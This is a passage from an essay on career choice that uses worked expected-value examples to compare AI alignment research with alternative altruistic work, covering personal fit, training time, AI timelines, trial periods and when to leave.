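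Differences in performance can be very large. 80,000 Hours cites a study of leaders in several fields in which the top 10% made about half of the contributions and the bottom 50% about 15%. On average, a person in the top 10% contributed about 17 times as much as one in the bottom half. Some of that gap is luck, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, so a person can't multiply her expected impact by 17 just by finding work that suits her.

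She also can't predict her fit very well. In the meta-analysis that the guide uses, structured interviews predicted job performance best, with a correlation of only 0.42. If fit were either good or poor, with equal chances, a correlation of 0.4 would mean guessing right 70% of the time.

People disagree about whether to start from personal fit or from importance. *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like* recommends listing high-impact careers before asking which of them would suit you. A reader replied that this is very hard for someone who has spent her adult life on one cause, and would instead encourage her to do as much good as she can within it. *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* recommends choosing the most important problem unless differences in fit outweigh differences in importance. This is sound advice if she compares the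 two. For example, if alignment is four times as important as her alternative but she would be a fifth as good at it, she should choose the alternative. The author later added that alignment research had come to seem less tractable, and policy work more so, which changes the importance side of the comparison.

### The full example

Here is one decision with all of these uncertainties in it. The numbers are illustrative.

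- She has ten working years and needs one year of training before her alignment work does any good.
- There is a 30% chance that AI ends the useful period after year 3, and a 70% chance that it doesn't end before year 10.
- Her alternative work does 1 unit of good a year.
- If strong misalignment is false, her alignment work does 4 units a year with good fit and 1 unit with poor fit, and the two are equally likely. If strong misalignment is true, it does nothing.
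- She puts the probability of strong misalignment, s, at 50%, and learns nothing more about it.

If she does alternative work throughout, she can expect 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.9 useful years, and so 7.9 units of good.

If she commits to alignment, training takes one year from each scenario, which leaves an average of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.9 useful years. Her fit averages 2.5 units a year, but the work has a 50% chance of being futile, so each year is worth 1.25 units on average. Her expected total is 6.9 × 1.25, or about 8.6 units.

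She can do better by training for a year, trying alignment research for a year, and leaving if her fit is poor. The trial year is worth 1.25. After it, she can expect 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 8 = 5.9 more useful years. If her fit is good, she stays, and each of those years is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. If it is poor, alignment would be worth only 0.5 a year, so she returns to her alternative, where each year is worth 1. The average is 1.5 a year, so her total is 1.25 + 5.9 × 1.5 = 10.1.

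| Plan | Expected good at s = 50% | Better than alternative work if s is below |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative work throughout | 7.9 | |
| Alignment throughout | 8.6 | 54% |
| Train, try for a year, leave if fit is poor | 10.1 | 65% |

The 65% comes from comparing her possible gain and loss. If strong misalignment is false, the trial plan averages 17.25 units, which is 9.35 more than alternative work. If it is true, the plan averages 2.95 units, which is 4.95 less than alternative work, because she wastes two years if her fit is poor and her whole career if it is good. The plan breaks even when strong misalignment is 9.35/4.95, or about 1.9, times as likely to be true as false, which is a probability of about 65%.

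At an s of 90%, alternative work is clearly better. Even with good fit, a year of alignment research would be worth only 0.4, so she would leave after the trial whatever she learned about her fit. She would get about 6.2 units instead of 7.9. Committing to alignment throughout would give her 1.7.

Splitting every week equally between the two kinds of work, without the option to leave, is worse than choosing either. She would get half of the 7.9 units that full-time alternative work would produce, but her part-time training would take two years, and her half-time research after that would be worth about 3.7 units. The total is only 7.6 units because she needs the full training but uses it half as much.

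80,000 Hours' *When should you settle in your career?* likewise recommends trying the option with the highest upside first if it is possible to go back. One of its examples compares a safe corporate job, taken in order to donate, with an AI policy career that would do twice as much good but has only a 25% chance of working out. If a failed attempt achieves nothing, trying policy first does more expected good only when the attempt takes less than a third of the person's remaining time. That limit is just over three years for someone with ten years left and about thirteen for someone with forty.

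### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the table changes one thing in the example and keeps s at 50%.

| Change | Alternative work | Trial plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 10.1 |
| She needs no training | 7.9 | 11.6 |
| Training takes two years | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| Training takes three years | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| The chance of good fit is 10% | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| Good fit is worth 2.5 units a year instead of 4 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
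| The chance of AI after year 3 is 50% | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Alternative work does 1.5 units a year | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| The trial judges her fit correctly only 80% of the time | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| She can return only to work worth 0.5 a year | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| She has only a 50% chance of finding an alignment job after training | 7.9 | 8.5 |

Training time varies with background. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a strong software engineer could apply immediately for jobs that contribute to experiments, even without experience in machine learning. The row without training applies to her. For someone who needs three years of study, the alternative is the better choice in this example, unless she can do useful work while studying.

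Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* (2026) that training is still worthwhile even if AI arrives fairly soon. He recommends planning over five to ten years, and estimates that a year of training that raises someone's productivity by 20% makes up for the lost work in four or five years. The result is similar for the person in the example. She would have to do 7.9 years' worth of good in 6.9 years, so the training is worthwhile if it raises her yearly output by more than about 14%.

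The row about finding a job deserves more attention than it usually gets. Todd says in an interview described by Qureshi (2026) that people can enter AI policy, communications or operations work in a couple of months, even without an AI background. *an ai safety career switch postmortem* describes a much worse experience. Its author left software development, took a master's degree that many Canadian policy workers had taken, completed a government internship, and then applied for every relevant government job and to organisations linked to a major AI safety report. None offered an interview, although researchers and officials had said the author sounded extremely well qualified.

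An older account, *I'm leaving AI alignment*, describes four years of trying to become an independent alignment researcher. Paul Christiano funded the author for nine months starting in 2019, and two funds then rejected the author's applications. The author left alignment but urged readers to stay.

Two failures can't show how often people fail, and the postmortem warns against basing a decision on one. The successes that career advisers publish are no better as a sample. For instance, 80,000 Hours describes an urban-planning consultant close to retirement who retrained and joined a group building a lie detector for language models. Someone deciding whether to retrain needs to estimate her own chance of getting a job. If she would return to her alternative work as soon as her training ended without a job, the calculation favors trying when that chance is above about 31%. If she would spend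 another year applying before giving up, the threshold rises to about 48%.

### Which estimate to improve first

Suppose someone could tell her one fact before she started. In the original example, these are the gains from knowing each:

| Fact learned at the start | Gain in expected good |
|---|---|
| Whether strong misalignment is true | 2.5 |
| Whether her fit is good | 0.75 |
| Whether AI arrives early | 0.08 |

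Knowing the date is worth little to her, about four weeks of alternative work. If she knew that AI would arrive after year 3, she would skip the training, but gain only a quarter of a unit. *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022), by someone who then worked on policy at OpenAI, argues more generally that most of the right actions are the same across any reasonable range of dates. A reader objected that dates do matter for choosing a research project. With five years left, he would scale up the best existing methods, and with ten he would look for new ideas that others could scale up later. Both can be right, since she may need a better forecast to choose a project than to choose a field.

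Knowing whether strong misalignment is true would help her most, but she has little chance of finding out. The results of 2025 and 2026 left her estimate roughly unchanged. Within months, though, she can learn how well she suits the work and how likely she is to be hired.

80,000 Hours recommends starting with the tests that take the least time. She would first read for a few hours, then talk to people in the field, then spend one to four weeks on a project or a round of job applications, and only then consider an internship or a degree. The person who wrote the postmortem might have learned more from sending twenty job applications before the master's degree than from the encouragement of experts.

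Quick tests are easy to overrate, though. In the example, the trial plan is worthwhile if her chance of good fit is above about 20%. If a test is right 70% of the time and goes badly, her chance falls from 50% to 30%, so she should still train. A discouraging conversation or one rejected application is probably weaker evidence than that. She should give up before training only if several tests go badly or she finds that she hates the work.

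### When to review and what to write down

People find it hard to judge their own projects after putting years into them, so she should decide in advance what would make her leave. 80,000 Hours suggests that an aspiring academic commit to reconsidering if she hasn't published a certain number of papers by a certain date. In the example, at an s of 50%, she should leave if her trial year suggests that her research would be worth less than 2 units a year if it can succeed at all. With good fit, she should leave if s rises above 75%. Because she has already done the training, this threshold is higher than the 65% at which she should decline to start.

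She can't observe "units of good", so she has to choose signs that she can. She might write, "By the end of my trial year, an experienced researcher has built on something I did, and somebody has offered to pay for another year. Otherwise I go back." A trigger for s could be a result like the earlier one, where a team either keeps finding dangerous goals hidden in models more capable than its tools or can no longer find them. She should also write down what would bring her back.

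80,000 Hours recommends a review every 6 to 24 months. In the example, extending the trial from one year to two loses only 0.25 units if one year is enough to reveal her fit. If she could judge her fit correctly 80% of the time after one year and 95% after two, the longer trial would yield 9.7 units instead of 9.2. Research often takes more than a year to show results, so a review at twelve months could check for obvious failure and leave the main decision until twenty-four months. Between reviews she should mostly get on with the work, because weekly doubts about her career would tend to reflect her moods rather than her fit.

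At the review, people usually feel pressure to stay. 80,000 Hours cites a study by the economist Steven Levitt in which 22,500 people who couldn't decide about a big change in their lives flipped a coin. Those who made an important change later reported being 2.2 points happier on a ten-point scale. The guide concludes that undecided people should probably quit. But Levitt measured happiness, not the good people did for others. The same rule would also move an undecided malaria worker into alignment and an undecided alignment researcher out of it, so it is more useful for correcting inertia than for choosing between the fields.

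A researcher can leave a job without leaving the field. In *Reflections on AISI*, a research director at the UK AI Security Institute calls the job his favourite so far, but he was leaving for family reasons and planned to start a nonprofit for alignment research. A researcher who is exhausted or badly managed should ask whether a different employer would solve the problem before she concludes that she is a poor fit for the field.

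Leaving is also easier for someone who has kept her alternative open. In the second-to-last row of the table, she can return only to work worth 0.5 a year, so the option to leave is worth nothing, because poor-fit alignment work is worth 0.5 too. Having skills that both fields need protects her from this. According to Qureshi, organisations that Todd's group considers impactful report shortages in communications and operations (which includes management, hiring and accounting). A malaria charity needs these skills too. Programming and statistics are also useful in both fields, but detailed knowledge of one company's models is not. She could also keep a licence current, or spend a day a month advising her old employer.

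80,000 Hours distinguishes this from keeping one's options open by taking a generally prestigious job, which can become an excuse for not deciding. It recommends writing down a preferred plan, some nearby alternatives, and a temporary fallback that would pay the bills. For her, these might be alignment research, work on delaying dangerous AI, and her old job. The fallback also matters because people can become exhausted. The person who wrote the postmortem had put life on hold for a year and no longer had the energy to continue, even if it was a good idea. Someone who has savings and a date for stopping is less likely to reach that point.

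### Are these numbers too soft to act on?

Nobody can show that a well-suited researcher does 4 units of good a year, or that s is 50% rather than 40%. The difference between 10.1 and 7.9 looks precise only because the arithmetic is exact. A critic could add that anyone who wants to do alignment research will find numbers to justify it.

She can guard against the second problem by writing down her estimates before she calculates anything, and by getting estimates from people who don't share her hopes. To estimate fit, 80,000 Hours suggests averaging at least five predictions. The organisation announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach* (2025) that it would concentrate on helping people make the transition to AGI go well, so she shouldn't treat its enthusiasm for AI careers as neutral. Its guidance on testing a career, however, applies equally to malaria work.

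Some of these estimates need less precision than others. As with the simpler break-even rule, she only needs to know whether s is above or below a threshold, here 65%. Her estimate of when AI will arrive can also be rough, because with the other assumptions unchanged, the trial plan is better unless the chance of early AI is above about 93%.

The 4 is the least certain number. At an s of 50%, the trial is worthwhile only if alignment work would be worth at least 2.7 times her alternative work should she prove a good fit, and the earlier estimates of what a researcher achieves differed by a factor of tens of thousands. A sceptic who thinks the true figure is 1 should do something else. Avoiding numbers wouldn't settle that disagreement, because a person who stays at the malaria charity is also guessing how much alignment researchers achieve.

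When the results for two plans are close, as with 8.5 and 7.9, she should ignore the difference and choose the work she is more likely to still be doing well in five years.
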